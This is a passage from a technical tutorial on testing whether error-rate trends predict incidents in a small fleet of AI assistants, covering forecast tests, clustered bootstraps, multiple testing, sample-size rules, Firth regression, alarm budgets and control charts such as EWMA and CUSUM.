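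| 5% | 6% | 4.9% | −1.20 | −0.20 |
| Average | | | −0.47 | 0.53 |

The slope moved the forecast in the right direction two times out of three, but too far. The uncorrected average is negative because adding the slope made the forecasts worse. The corrected average is still positive because it depends on the direction of the move. A significant Clark–West result is therefore evidence that the trend contains information, but it does not show that the fitted model is ready to use. In this example, the errors would have been smallest if the forecast had moved only about a quarter of the way from the first forecast to the second.

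In Clark and West's 48 sets of simulations, a nominal 10% test typically had a false-positive rate below 1% without the correction and about 8% with it. They had no formal proof that normal critical values suffice and relied on numerical tables and simulations. When weekly forecasts look four weeks ahead, the errors of successive forecasts share up to three weeks of events, so the standard error has to allow for that correlation. In small samples, a bootstrap did better. With 24 assistants, the operator should also average $a$ across the fleet each week before testing, so that a week in which every assistant got worse counts as one event.

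This comparison is closely related to Granger causality. One series Granger-causes another if its past improves forecasts of the other beyond what the other's own past provides. For example, complaints Granger-cause audited errors if a rise in complaints helps predict errors in a model that already includes past errors. The definition does not cover using the slope of the error rate to predict the future error rate, because the slope is calculated from that rate's own past. Testing the slope only shows how much of that past is useful for prediction.

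Dória and Campos (2026), in *Understanding Online Failure Prediction in Linux Through Complementary Multi-View Explainability*, used Granger causality tests to trace how failures spread between parts of an operating system, such as memory and disk. These tests do not establish a cause. For example, a new product line could raise complaints this week and audited errors next month, but suppressing the complaints would not prevent the errors.

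### Repeated rows from the same assistants

One-week labels stop a single incident from counting several times, but they do not make the 960 rows independent. An assistant with an unusually difficult job may have three incidents for reasons that its level and slope do not reflect. The likelihood-ratio test still counts those incidents as three independent pieces of evidence.

The simplest way to account for correlation between rows from the same assistant is to use a cluster-robust standard error. Each row contributes a term to the uncertainty, roughly the gap between the outcome and the predicted risk multiplied by the slope. The ordinary formula treats these terms as independent. The robust formula adds them up within each assistant before squaring, so terms with the same sign increase the estimated uncertainty. If this raised the standard error in the running example from 0.17 to 0.21,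 the Wald ratio would fall from 1.76 to 1.43 and the p-value would rise from 0.08 to 0.15. The method needs many clusters, and with 24 assistants the robust standard error may still be too small.

Resampling whole assistants, known as a clustered bootstrap, gives a useful check:

1. Draw 24 assistants at random with replacement, keeping all the weeks of each one.
2. Refit both models, repeating every choice that depended on the data, such as the scale for the level.
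3. Record the slope's coefficient, and measure the gain in AUC and log loss on the assistants left out of the draw (about nine on average).
4. Repeat this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the coefficients form an interval, and the average gain on the left-out assistants estimates the gain on new ones.

The interval depends on how widely the incidents are spread across assistants. If 18 assistants had one incident each, the number of incidents in a draw has a standard deviation of about 2. If six assistants had three each, the standard deviation is more than 6, because a draw may include those six many times or hardly at all.

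A bootstrap must refit the models in each resample, because reusing the original risk scores ignores the uncertainty in the coefficients. In simulations by Pepe and colleagues, a bootstrap that reused the scores detected useful features about as rarely as DeLong's test did. *Comparing ROC curves derived from regression models* (2013) reports that a suitable resampling scheme can correct the AUC test, but still favors the Wald or likelihood-ratio test.

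The operator should also calculate the gain within each draw instead of comparing two separate intervals. Bu and colleagues resampled whole training runs and got an interval of 0.655 to 0.885 for their slope's AUC, even though 31 of the 64 runs had failed. The difference between two AUCs this uncertain can be known much more precisely, because an unusually easy set of runs raises both.

### Cross-validation and the order of time

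Cross-validation measures performance on held-out rows, but it makes significance tests harder. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight-ninths of their rows, so the ten gains are not independent. In *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) found that 97% of 210 studies in leading journals ignored this dependence. Repeating cross-validation makes the problem worse because it adds results without adding data. In their simulations with two equally good models, common tests gave false positives about 19% of the time after one round of ten-fold cross-validation and 77% after 30 rounds.

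DeLong's test had false-positive rates of 21% and 77% on cross-validated predictions from one dataset. It is therefore too lenient here, although it is too cautious for nested models on their own training data. Zeng and colleagues propose splitting the data in half to get pairs of independent results, which can be used to estimate the correlation between folds. With 18 incidents, each half would have about nine. For a small fleet, it is better to run one test of the coefficient and report the cross-validated gains as estimates, without their own p-values.

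A model for the same assistants needs to be validated in time order. With a four-week horizon, the operator could fit both models at the end of week 20, using rows up to week 16. The models then predict for weeks 20 to 23, and the operator refits them at the end of week 24 with four more weeks of labels. If the operator continues to week 36, the last week with complete follow-up, there are 17 weeks of predictions. About nine incidents begin in that period if they are spread evenly.

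The training data can grow at each step or cover a fixed number of recent weeks. A growing set makes better use of rare incidents, while a fixed window adapts faster if the relation between trends and incidents changes. Either way, smoothing weights, reference averages and any thresholds must come from the training weeks alone. Dória and Campos applied a stricter version of this rule. They fixed their features and thresholds using one kind of computing workload, then tested on two others without retraining, and still detected 91% to 94% of failures.

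### Ten metrics and four windows

A dashboard with ten metrics and four possible slope windows has 40 trend features to test. If none of them has any value, an average of two tests should still give p-values below 0.05 by chance. If the tests were independent, an operator who reported only the best of the 40 would have an 87% chance of reporting a false positive.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each p-value must then be below 0.05/40, or 0.00125, which requires a likelihood-ratio statistic of about 10.4. The statistic in the running example is 3.1, well below that. The correction is stricter than necessary because slopes over six and eight weeks are nearly the same feature. The operator can instead simulate incidents from the level-only model, run all 40 tests on each simulation and keep the largest statistic.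 The statistic from the real data then has to exceed 95% of those maxima.

For a first search through many metrics, the operator can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of false findings among those accepted, while Bonferroni limits the chance of accepting even one. With 40 p-values, the operator sorts them from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05 × 1/40, the second with 0.05 × 2/40, and so on, then accepts every finding up to the last p-value that falls within its limit. Suppose the three smallest are 0.0008, 0.0021 and 0.0035 and the rest are above 0.05. The first three limits are 0.00125, 0.0025 and 0.00375, so all three findings are accepted, whereas Bonferroni would accept only the first.

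The count should include every version the analyst tried, such as those with other horizons, definitions of an incident or scales for the level. Testing one trend against several baselines requires a correction only if beating any one of them would count as success. If the operator requires the trend to beat all of them, each additional test makes success harder, so no correction is necessary.

A trend feature that the operator chose in advance needs no correction for multiple testing. The operator can still explore the other 39 features, but should confirm any promising ones on later incidents.

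### What to report

- The number of incidents, the number of assistants that had them, and the number of rows.
- The baseline, the trend feature, its window and the horizon, with the date on which the operator fixed them.
- The sign and size of the trend's coefficient, with an interval that allows for repeated rows from the same assistant. For example: "at the same level, a two-point rise multiplies the odds by 1.8".
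- One test of that coefficient, stating whether it is one-sided or two-sided.
- The change in AUC, log loss and Brier score on data that the fitting did not use, with the AUC split into its within-system and between-system parts.
- A calibration plot for both models.
- False alarms per month with and without the trend, at the same share of incidents caught.
- How the operator split the data, and whether the test weeks came after the training weeks.
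- The number of trend features and other variations tried, including those that failed, and the correction for them.

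## How many incidents are needed

The p-value of about 0.08 in the running example could mean that the slope is useless, or that 18 incidents are too few to show its value. With a few calculations, the operator can work out in advance how much 18 incidents can show.

### Why quiet weeks add so little

The AUC compares every row that preceded an incident with every quiet row, meaning a row that did not. Hanley and McNeil (1982) give its standard error as

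$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}}$$

Here $A$ is the AUC, $n_1$ is the number of incident rows and $n_0$ the number of quiet rows. $Q_1$ is the probability that two random incident rows both score higher than one quiet row, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one incident row scores higher than two quiet rows. The usual approximations are $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$.

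If the level-only model has an AUC of 0.75, then $Q_1$ is 0.600 and $Q_2$ is 0.643. With one-week labels there are 18 incident rows and 942 quiet ones, so the three terms in the numerator are 0.19, 0.64 and 75.62. Dividing their sum by 18 × 942 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.067, so the 95% interval is 0.62 to 0.88.

The third term makes up nearly all of the total. Both it and the denominator grow in proportion to the number of quiet rows, so that number cancels. This leaves roughly $(Q_2 - A^2)/n_1$, which, of the two counts, depends only on the number of incidents.

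| Incident rows | Quiet rows | Standard error of the AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 180 | 0.069 |
| 18 | 942 | 0.067 |
| 18 | 9,420 | 0.067 |
| 72 | 888 | 0.034 |

Ten times as many quiet weeks would make no visible difference. If a feature takes a lot of computation, an operator could calculate it for only 180 of the quiet weeks and lose almost nothing. The last row requires 72 separate incidents, not 72 overlapping rows from the same 18 incidents.

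### Incidents needed to detect a gain

The AUCs of two models tested on the same rows are correlated. If both have the same standard error and the correlation is $r$, the standard error of their difference is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \text{SE} \times \sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

With $r = 0.9$, the standard error of the gain in AUC is 0.030. If adding the slope raised the AUC by 0.02, the 95% interval for the gain would run from −0.04 to 0.08.

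Power is the chance of a significant result when the effect is real. For 80% power in a two-sided 5% test, the true gain has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of incidents, so detecting a gain of 0.02 takes about

$$18 \times \left(\frac{2.80 \times 0.030}{0.02}\right)^2 \approx 320$$

incidents. The fleet of 24 assistants would need almost 14 years to produce that many at its present rate. With 18 incidents, the power is about 10%.

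This calculation assumes that the operator fixed both models beforehand and tests them on new data, that the rows are independent, and that each incident makes one row positive. The correlation matters most:

| True gain in AUC | Incidents needed if $r = 0.9$ | Incidents needed if $r = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 320 | 160 |
| 0.03 | 140 | 70 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 25 |

Published intervals suggest how widely the correlation can vary. In the reinforcement-learning experiment by Bu and colleagues, they imply a correlation between the models with and without the slope of about 0.89 when the level was on its raw scale. The correlation was above 0.99 on a log scale because adding the slope hardly changed the ranking. A high correlation makes a given gain easier to detect but a large gain less likely.

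Testing the slope's coefficient takes fewer incidents than comparing AUCs. In the running example, the coefficient was 0.30 with a standard error of 0.17. If the true value is 0.30, 18 incidents give a power of about 42%, and reaching 80% power takes about 45 incidents. If the true value is 0.15, reaching 80% power takes about 180 incidents.

### Ten events per variable, and better rules

A common rule of thumb for prediction models calls for at least ten events per variable, counting every coefficient the analyst considered except the intercept. With 18 incidents, a model with one level and one slope has 18/2 = 9 events per variable. Adding a squared term for the level lowers the ratio to 6, and searching through 40 slopes lowers it to less than one half.

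The evidence for requiring at least ten events per variable is weak. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* (Van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues, 2016) examined three well-known simulation studies that disagreed. One supported the rule, another found serious problems mainly between two and four events per variable, and the third found problems even above ten. The paper's own simulations showed that results depended heavily on how researchers handled datasets in which a variable predicted the outcome perfectly. The total number of rows also affected the bias in the coefficients. *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues) adds that the studies behind the rule focused mainly on coefficients and less on the accuracy of predicted risks.

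Riley, Snell and colleagues, in *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model*, replace the rule with three criteria. The first limits overfitting, which makes predicted risks too extreme on new data. A shrinkage factor corrects for this by multiplying every coefficient by a number below 1, and the data should be large enough for that number to be at least 0.9. It is approximately

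$$S = 1 - \frac{p}{LR}$$

where $p$ is the number of coefficients considered and $LR$ is the drop in deviance from a constant-risk model. In the running example, the level and slope together lower the deviance from 178.8 to 164.9, so $S = 1 - 2/13.9 = 0.86$. The slope's coefficient would shrink from 0.30 to about 0.26.

To find the number of rows needed for a chosen $S$, the operator uses

$$n = \frac{p}{(S-1)\,\ln(1 - R^2/S)}$$

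Here $R^2$ is the Cox–Snell measure of fit that the operator expects on new data. It is always small for rare events, and with incidents in under 2% of rows it cannot exceed 0.17. The estimate from the running example is about 0.012, which gives a requirement of 1,450 system-weeks, or 27 incidents. If the true $R^2$ is half as large, 55 incidents are needed. An estimate of $R^2$ from 18 incidents is very rough, so it is safer to use a low value or one from an earlier study. The number of incidents needed also rises in proportion to $p$, so an operator who considered one level and 40 slopes would need about 560.

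The second criterion requires the model's apparent fit to be within 0.05 of its expected fit on new data, with fit rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In this example, any dataset that meets the first criterion also meets the second. The third criterion requires the average risk to be estimated to within five percentage points. That is far too loose here, since 29 rows would satisfy it. To estimate a weekly incident rate near 1.9% to within half a percentage point, the operator would need about 2,800 rows and 53 incidents.

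Twenty-seven incidents for two coefficients is about 14 per coefficient. In Riley and colleagues' two medical examples, the requirement is 4.8 events per coefficient for a model that predicts very well and 23 for one that predicts weakly, so no single ratio could suit both. These criteria also concern the model as a whole, so a dataset can be large enough to keep overfitting small but too small to show that the slope belongs in the model.

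Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models*, compared the shrinkage formula's recommendations with simulations of models with ten predictors. The two roughly agreed when the AUC was moderate, but the formula recommended far too little data when the AUC was 0.90. The simulations used event rates between 5% and 20%, so they do not cover incidents as rare as those in the running example.

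Checking a finished model on a new fleet takes even more incidents. *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model* (Riley, Debray and colleagues, 2021) uses mechanical heart valve failure as its worked example, with an expected event rate of 1.8%, almost the same as the incident rate here. Measuring that model's calibration and ranking precisely takes at least 9,835 patients and 177 events. The 24 assistants would take about eight years to supply 9,835 system-weeks.

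A more flexible method does not solve the shortage of incidents. According to Riley and colleagues, random forests and neural networks can need more than ten times as many events per predictor as logistic regression.

### Separation and Firth regression

Suppose five of the 18 incidents were data leaks, and the operator wants to know whether leaks in particular follow rising error rates. The error rate was rising in 300 of the 960 system-weeks, and all five leaks followed one of those weeks.

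| Error rate | Leak followed | No leak |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | 5 | 295 |
| Not rising | 0 | 660 |

The odds ratio is (5 × 660)/(295 × 0), which is infinite. Statisticians call this separation. It occurs when a feature, or a combination of features, divides the rows so that at least one side contains only rows with the outcome or only rows without it. *Bring More Data!* gives a two-by-two table with one empty cell as the simplest case. Logistic regression then has no best coefficient, because a larger one always fits slightly better. The software eventually stops and prints a huge number that depends on its settings. If one of the five leaks had followed a week without a rise, the odds ratio would have been 8.9.

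A very good predictor can cause the same problem. On a second task in the study by Bu and colleagues, 11 of 32 training runs failed, and the level alone ranked them almost perfectly. The resulting separation made it impossible to tell whether the slope added anything.

Firth regression is the usual remedy. It maximises a penalised version of the log-likelihood:

$$\ln L(\beta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln|I(\beta)|$$

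Here $L$ is the likelihood, $\beta$ stands for the coefficients, and $|I(\beta)|$ is the determinant of the information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the coefficients. As a coefficient goes towards infinity, this determinant falls towards zero and the penalised value drops, so the best coefficient is always finite. In a two-by-two table, the method amounts to adding half a case to each cell. The odds ratio for leaks becomes (5.5 × 660.5)/(295.5 × 0.5), or about 25. This estimate is still very uncertain, so the operator should report its interval.

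Firth regression also corrects a bias in ordinary logistic regression, which overestimates the size of coefficients when events are few. In simulations by van Smeden and colleagues with six to ten events per variable, ordinary coefficients were too large by 8.4% on average, compared with 0.4% for Firth's. However, the half cases that the penalty adds raise the predicted risks of rare events, so the model for leaks predicts six in the 960 weeks when only five occurred. Re-estimating the intercept after the fit, with the other coefficients held fixed, removes this error.

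### Other errors that small numbers cause

Statistically significant results from small studies exaggerate the effect even if the estimation method is unbiased. Suppose the slope's true coefficient is 0.15, with a standard error of 0.17. An estimate has to exceed 0.33, more than twice the true value, to be significant. About one study in seven would get such an estimate, and those estimates would average 0.42. That average implies that a two-point rise multiplies the odds of an incident by about 2.3, when the true figure is 1.35. An operator who used the published figure to set an alarm would find that it predicted incidents less well than expected, even if the systems hadn't changed.

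Shrinkage offers only partial protection. Riley and colleagues point out that the shrinkage factor is also estimated from the data and is imprecise in small samples. When a model looks excellent by chance, the estimate tends to apply too little shrinkage.

Leave-one-out cross-validation can cause the opposite error and make a useless feature look worse than guessing. For example, a model with no features gives each held-out row the incident rate of the remaining 959 rows. That rate is 17/959 (1.77%) when the held-out row is an incident row and 18/959 (1.88%) when it is a quiet row. Every incident row therefore gets a lower score than every quiet row, and the AUC is 0 instead of 0.5.

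A weak feature only partly hides this effect. Bu and colleagues tested the share of inactive units in a neural network as a warning sign. The share's own AUC was 0.530, close to guessing, but its leave-one-out AUC was 0.381. Someone who saw only the second number might conclude that inactive units were a sign of safety. The operator can avoid this by holding out several assistants at a time and calculating the AUC separately within each held-out group that has incidents.

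Groups without incidents are also easy to overinterpret. When none of $n$ independent cases has an event, the upper 95% limit on the event rate is $3.84/(n + 3.84)$ by the Wilson method, a standard way to calculate an interval for a proportion. On one of the tasks that Bu and colleagues studied, none of 12 training runs failed, which still allows a failure rate of up to 24%. Ruling out a rate of 10% takes at least 35 runs without a failure.

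In the running example, two assistants might go all 40 weeks without an incident. Their 80 system-weeks are compatible with a weekly incident rate of up to 4.6%, more than twice the fleet's average. Even if both were exactly as risky as the rest, there would be a 22% chance of no incidents between them.

### When a null result means no useful gain

A trend that fails a significance test may have no value, or the study may have been too small to detect its value. A confidence interval can distinguish the two if the operator first decides on the smallest gain that would justify adding the trend. Suppose that gain is 0.03 in AUC. If the whole interval lies below 0.03, the operator can drop the trend. If the interval includes both zero and values above 0.03, the study was too small to tell whether the trend is worth adding.

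The table applies this threshold to the running example and to three comparisons by Bu and colleagues, all from the same 64 training runs.

| Comparison | Gain in AUC (95% interval) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Running example: slope added to the level | 0.02 (−0.04 to 0.08) | Undecided |
| Slope from a longer window instead of the original one | 0.031 (−0.026 to 0.089) | Undecided |
| Slope added to the log level | −0.002 (−0.006 to 0.002) | No useful gain |
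| Slope added to the raw level | 0.065 (0.006 to 0.123) | Some gain, perhaps too small to be useful |

None of the first three results is statistically significant, but only the third is evidence against a useful gain. The intervals from the training runs are approximate because they come from DeLong's method and two of them compare nested models. In a likelihood-ratio test on the full data, adding the slope to the log level improved the fit (p = 0.004), but the ranking did not improve.

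Showing that a trend is useless also takes many incidents. If the true gain is zero and the AUCs correlate at 0.9, the operator needs about 110 incidents for an 80% chance that the one-sided 95% upper limit on the gain falls below 0.03. With 18 incidents, the result will probably be "undecided" whether or not the trend helps.

### Getting more information from a small fleet

**Pooling systems.** The 24 assistants averaged fewer than one incident each, too few to estimate a slope coefficient for any single assistant. A hierarchical model assumes that the coefficients of different systems or fleets vary around a common average, and it pulls each estimate towards that average. Suppose other organisations' fleets have coefficients that average 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The running example's estimate of 0.30, which has a standard error of 0.17, then gets about a quarter of the weight,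 and the combined estimate is 0.15 with a standard error of 0.09. The combined estimate is much more precise, but it relies on the other fleets being similar and on everyone defining incidents in the same way.

*A Transferable Autologistic Model for Predicting Rare Failures in Heterogeneous Equipment* (Benamirouche, Ziou and Fass, 2026) uses a related approach for machines with different sensors. It learns a common model from 17 refrigerators, then uses that model as the starting assumption for each of ten others and adjusts it with that machine's limited data. The refrigerators were simulated, so the study is a better guide to the method than to its performance on real failures.

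The operator can instead predict a number, the audited error rate four weeks ahead. The effective sample size is then the total number of cases instead of the number of incidents, according to *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*. If the operator uses only every fourth week to limit overlap, the fleet supplies about 216 rows. If these rows were independent, they would give 80% power to detect a slope that explains 3.6% of the variation that the level leaves unexplained. However, a trend may predict next month's error rate well and still give no warning of serious incidents, which may have other causes.

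**Counting near-misses.** Adding 60 near-misses to the 18 incidents would halve the standard error of the slope's coefficient, if both kinds of event have the same warning signs. If the coefficient is 0.30 for incidents but only 0.10 for near-misses, the combined coefficient is about 0.15. The test is then no more powerful than before, because the coefficient has halved along with its standard error. Also, if staff check an assistant more closely when its error rate rises, they will find more near-misses after rises even if the risk is unchanged.

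**Auditing more outputs.** Larger audits make the measured slope less noisy, though they add no incidents. Raising each audit from 400 outputs to 1,600 would raise the reliability of a four-week slope from 21% to 51%, if true slopes vary by 0.25 points per week as assumed earlier. The number of incidents needed to detect a given effect of the true slope is inversely proportional to that reliability, so it would fall by about 60%. However, reviewers would have to grade over 1.1 million more outputs in 40 weeks.

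Part of the noise in a weekly audit comes from drawing harder questions in some weeks than in others. Giving an assistant the same 400 questions every week removes that part. If results on the same items correlate at 0.8 from one week to the next, the standard error of a weekly change falls from 1.54 points to 0.69, the same as with 2,000 fresh outputs each week. But a fixed set cannot show changes in what users ask, and it becomes less informative if developers tune the assistant to those questions.

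Engineers can deliberately break a test copy of an assistant, for example by letting its search documents go out of date, and record exactly when the fault began. They can do this hundreds of times, so it is a good way to measure how quickly a trend feature responds to each kind of fault. These tests cannot show how often real incidents follow a trend, because the engineers choose how each fault develops. If they make every fault worsen gradually, a slope will seem to give excellent warning, even if most real failures in the fleet are sudden.

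## Turning levels and trends into an alarm

The operator needs a threshold to decide whether an assistant's risk of an incident, say 12%, is high enough to act on. A lower threshold catches more incidents but causes more false alarms, so the operator sets a false-alarm budget, which is the number of false alarms they will accept per period. The operator lowers the threshold on past data until the budget is used up, then keeps that threshold fixed for the test weeks.

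Two rules can be compared fairly only at the same number of false alarms. Suppose a level rule catches 8 of the 18 incidents with 10 false alarms, and a rule that adds a slope catches 11 with 25 false alarms. The second rule may not be better, because the level rule might catch 12 if its threshold were lowered until it also gave 25.

A monitor with a good AUC can still make a poor alarm. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, applied a lightweight monitor to 1,882 recorded AI agent runs from another project. The AUC was 0.745, but when false alarms were limited to 5% of healthy runs, the monitor caught only 4.8% of the failed runs, about as many as random selection would.

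The operator should also count incidents rather than rows. A rule that flags all four Fridays before each of three incidents gets 12 rows right. A rule that flags one Friday before each of nine incidents gets only nine right, but it is more useful because it warns of more incidents. Flags in consecutive weeks count as one alarm, whether correct or false.

Median lead times can also be misleading. A rule that catches two incidents four weeks ahead has a median lead time of four weeks. A second rule that catches the same two equally early, and six more one week ahead, is better but has a median of one week. It is safer to report how many of the 18 incidents each rule catches at least one, two and three weeks ahead.

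### Scoring alarms against random ones

In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) built most of these rules into an evaluation protocol called PREWARN. They tested it on a failure in which a language model repeats itself in a loop until it reaches its length limit. The onset is the first token (a short piece of text) of the first loop. Each monitor scores every token as the model writes, and its threshold is the lowest that raises an alarm on at most 5% of healthy validation responses.

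The reference monitor flags tokens at random, with a probability set to use the same budget. The table shows the share of all looping responses in which the first alarm came before the onset. Each value is the product of two published figures, the share of loops that raised any alarm and the share of those alarms that came early.

| Monitor | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe (a linear classifier of the model's internal activations) | 66% | 59% | 26% |
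| Best rule that measures repetition in the text | 28% | 36% | 20% |
| Random alarms | 8% | 10% | 6% |

Over all loops, the repetition rule did much better than random alarms, which missed about two-thirds of the loops altogether. De Negri and colleagues conclude that no simple rule warned much more often than random alarms, but that is true only among the loops with an alarm. For Apertus, the repetition rule warned in 30% of those loops and random alarms in 25%.

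AUC did not reflect most of the differences in timing. A rule that fired only at the length limit had an AUC above 0.998 on all three models, although it could not give any warning. Counting rows was also misleading. Retraining some of the layers below the Apertus probe raised the share of tokens it flagged just before the onset from 19% to 52%, but the share of loops with an early alarm rose only from 66% to 70%, because most of the new flags were in responses that already had one.

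None of these monitors used a slope, but any alarm can be compared with random flagging. If the operator of the 24 assistants flagged 24 of the 960 system-weeks at random, about 10% of incidents, or roughly two of the 18, would have a flag in the four weeks before them. Catching two incidents with 24 alarms is therefore no evidence of skill.

### Four control charts on one series

A control chart compares each new reading with what the operator expects from a healthy process. Manufacturers developed the standard charts, and the four below differ mainly in how much past data they use. In this invented series, an assistant's true error rate starts near 5% and climbs slowly. A single audit estimates that rate with a standard error of 1.09 percentage points.

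The limits for the first three charts allow about one false alarm in 740 readings, or one every 31 weeks across the fleet. This assumes that healthy readings follow a normal distribution with a mean of exactly 5%.

A **Shewhart chart** raises an alarm when a single reading is more than three standard errors above the reference, which here means above 8.27%. Earlier readings don't affect it. Error counts are slightly skewed, so with a true rate of 5%, readings would actually cross this line about once in 500 audits, which is one reason to check textbook limits against healthy data.

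**Exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA).** This chart uses the same kind of smoothing as the filtered level, with a fixed weight on the newest reading:

$$A_t = 0.2\,y_t + 0.8\,A_{t-1}$$

The average has a third of the standard error of one reading, so the limit can be much closer to 5%, at 6.04%.

**CUSUM (cumulative sum).** This chart adds up departures from the reference $\mu_0$, after subtracting a small allowance $k$ from each, and never falls below zero:

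$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + y_t - \mu_0 - k)$$

With $k$ at 0.55 points, half a standard error, the alarm limit is 5.2 points. In week 5, for example, the sum is 0.15 + 1.50 − 0.55 = 1.10.

The **Page–Hinkley test** keeps a running total without resetting it, and raises an alarm when the total has risen far enough above its lowest point so far. With a fixed reference and the same allowance, it gives the same numbers as CUSUM. The last column shows a version that replaces the fixed reference with the average of all readings to date.

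| Week | Audited error rate | EWMA | CUSUM | Page–Hinkley with a running average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.25% | 5.05% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.75% | 4.99% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5.75% | 5.14% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 4 | 5.50% | 5.21% | 0.15 | 0 |
| 5 | 6.50% | 5.47% | 1.10 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 6.00% | 5.58% | 1.55 | 0.23 |
| 7 | 7.00% | 5.86% | 3.00 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 6.50% | 5.99% | 3.95 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 7.25% | 6.24% (alarm) | 5.65 (alarm) | 1.54 |
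| 10 | 7.50% | 6.49% | 7.60 | 2.29 |

The Shewhart chart never raises an alarm, because no reading reaches 8.27%. The EWMA and CUSUM both raise one in week 9, as would Page–Hinkley with a fixed reference. With a running average, Page–Hinkley reaches only 2.29 by week 10, because the average rises with the readings. This version would need its own limit, and it would work better if a long healthy record came before the climb.

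These charts catch the drift without estimating a slope, because each week's reading stays above the reference and the small departures add up. If a rate climbs by $r$ points per week, its departures are $r$, $2r$, $3r$ and so on, so their sum grows with the square of time.

A slope alarm does worse on this series. The slope fitted to weeks 3 to 10 is 0.26 points per week, about 1.6 times its standard error. An alarm with a similar false-alarm rate would require a slope well over twice its standard error, so it would still not trigger in week 10.

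Accumulation helps more when the change is small. If the true rate jumps from 5% to 6.1% and stays there, the Shewhart chart takes 44 weeks on average to detect the change and CUSUM takes about 10. For a jump of 3.3 percentage points, both take about two weeks.

Accumulation also needs time. Dubey compared a monitor that used CUSUM with one that judged each step of an agent's run separately. The first caught more failures by 9 percentage points when the run ended within three steps of the fault, and by 40 points when it lasted nine steps or more. (The two monitors also scored the steps differently, so accumulation may not explain the whole gap.)

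### Alarms after several successive rises

The best-known trend rule in quality control raises an alarm after several readings in a row have each been higher than the one before. *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan*, which applied the rule to infection counts, gives six readings as the most common choice, though some authors use five or seven. If the process is stable and its readings are independent and never tie, the average wait for a false alarm is 144 readings when the rule requires five, 840 when it requires six and 5,760 when it requires seven.

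*Performance of the Control Chart Trend Rule Under Linear Shift* (Davis and Woodall, 1988) studied the trend rule under a steady drift, the situation it is meant for. Earlier research had already shown the rule to be ineffective when *Run Charts Revisited* (Anhøj and Olesen, 2014) was published, but hospitals still used it widely. That paper simulated readings whose mean rose by 0.3 standard deviations each time. The trend rule signalled in only about 20% of the charts, even with 100 readings. Two rules based on level, which detect long runs on one side of the median and too few crossings of it, signalled in almost every chart by 20 readings.

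The same weakness appears in the run length, the average number of readings before an alarm. The table compares the six-reading rule with the Shewhart chart on audits of the invented assistant, with sampling error held constant. The two have similar false-alarm rates.

| Weekly rise in the true error rate | Six readings in a row rising | One reading above 8.27% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 840 readings | 740 readings |
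| 0.11 points | about 400 | 18 |
| 0.33 points | about 125 | 8 |

At 0.33 points per week, the error rate would climb from 5% to over 40% before the trend rule typically triggered an alarm. The rule fails because a single fall breaks the sequence, and sampling noise makes falls common even when the underlying rate is climbing steadily. In the ten-week series above, the error rate never rises more than twice in a row. The rule also ignores how large the rises are and how high the error rate already is.

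Run rules do not seem to improve CUSUM either. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) re-examined CUSUM charts that also raise an alarm when two of the last two or three values pass a warning line set below the usual alarm limit. The earlier comparison had been unfair because of errors in the alarm limits. With correct limits, a plain CUSUM beat every version with the extra rule.

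### Approaching a hard limit, and using two windows

These results concern detecting a change. A slope is more useful when the operator already knows that a metric is moving and needs to predict when it will reach a fixed limit. Suppose one assistant's document store is 80% full and grows by two percentage points a week, while another's is steady at 90%. An alarm set at 85% would flag only the second, but the first will run out of space in ten weeks. If new storage takes 12 weeks to arrive, the operator must order it now for the first assistant.

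The forecast time to reach a limit is the distance to the limit divided by the slope. This works for storage, where readings have almost no noise and growth tends to continue, but much less well for audited errors. If a contract caps the error rate at 8%, an assistant at 6% that climbs by half a point per week would reach the cap in four weeks. But a slope measured over four weeks has a standard error of 0.49 points per week. If the true slope were one standard error higher, the assistant would reach the cap in two weeks, and if it were one standard error lower, in almost four years.

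The operator can use a level chart to detect the drift and then estimate its speed. The dissertation *The Design of GLR Control Charts for Process Monitoring* describes a chart that detects linear drift and, when it signals, also estimates when the drift began and how fast it is.

Engineers who run online services often combine a short and a long window in their alerts. For example, an alert might sound only when the share of failed requests is above 5% over both the last hour and the last five minutes. Suppose a fault makes 20% of requests fail for half an hour before staff fix it. The hourly average is 10% by then and stays above 5% for another 45 minutes, but the five-minute average falls below 5% almost at once, so the alert clears. The long window keeps brief noise from setting off the alert, and the short one confirms that the problem is still there.

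Both conditions in that alert test levels. An alert that required the short average to exceed the long one would test a trend, and it would stop firing once a high failure rate became steady.

### When healthy readings do not stay still

Because CUSUM is sensitive to small, lasting departures from its reference, it is equally sensitive to an error in the reference itself. Suppose the operator sets the reference for the invented assistant from eight audits, and their average is one standard error (0.39 points) too low. The average wait for a false alarm then falls from 740 weeks to about 70. An error of 0.55 points shortens it to 35 weeks.

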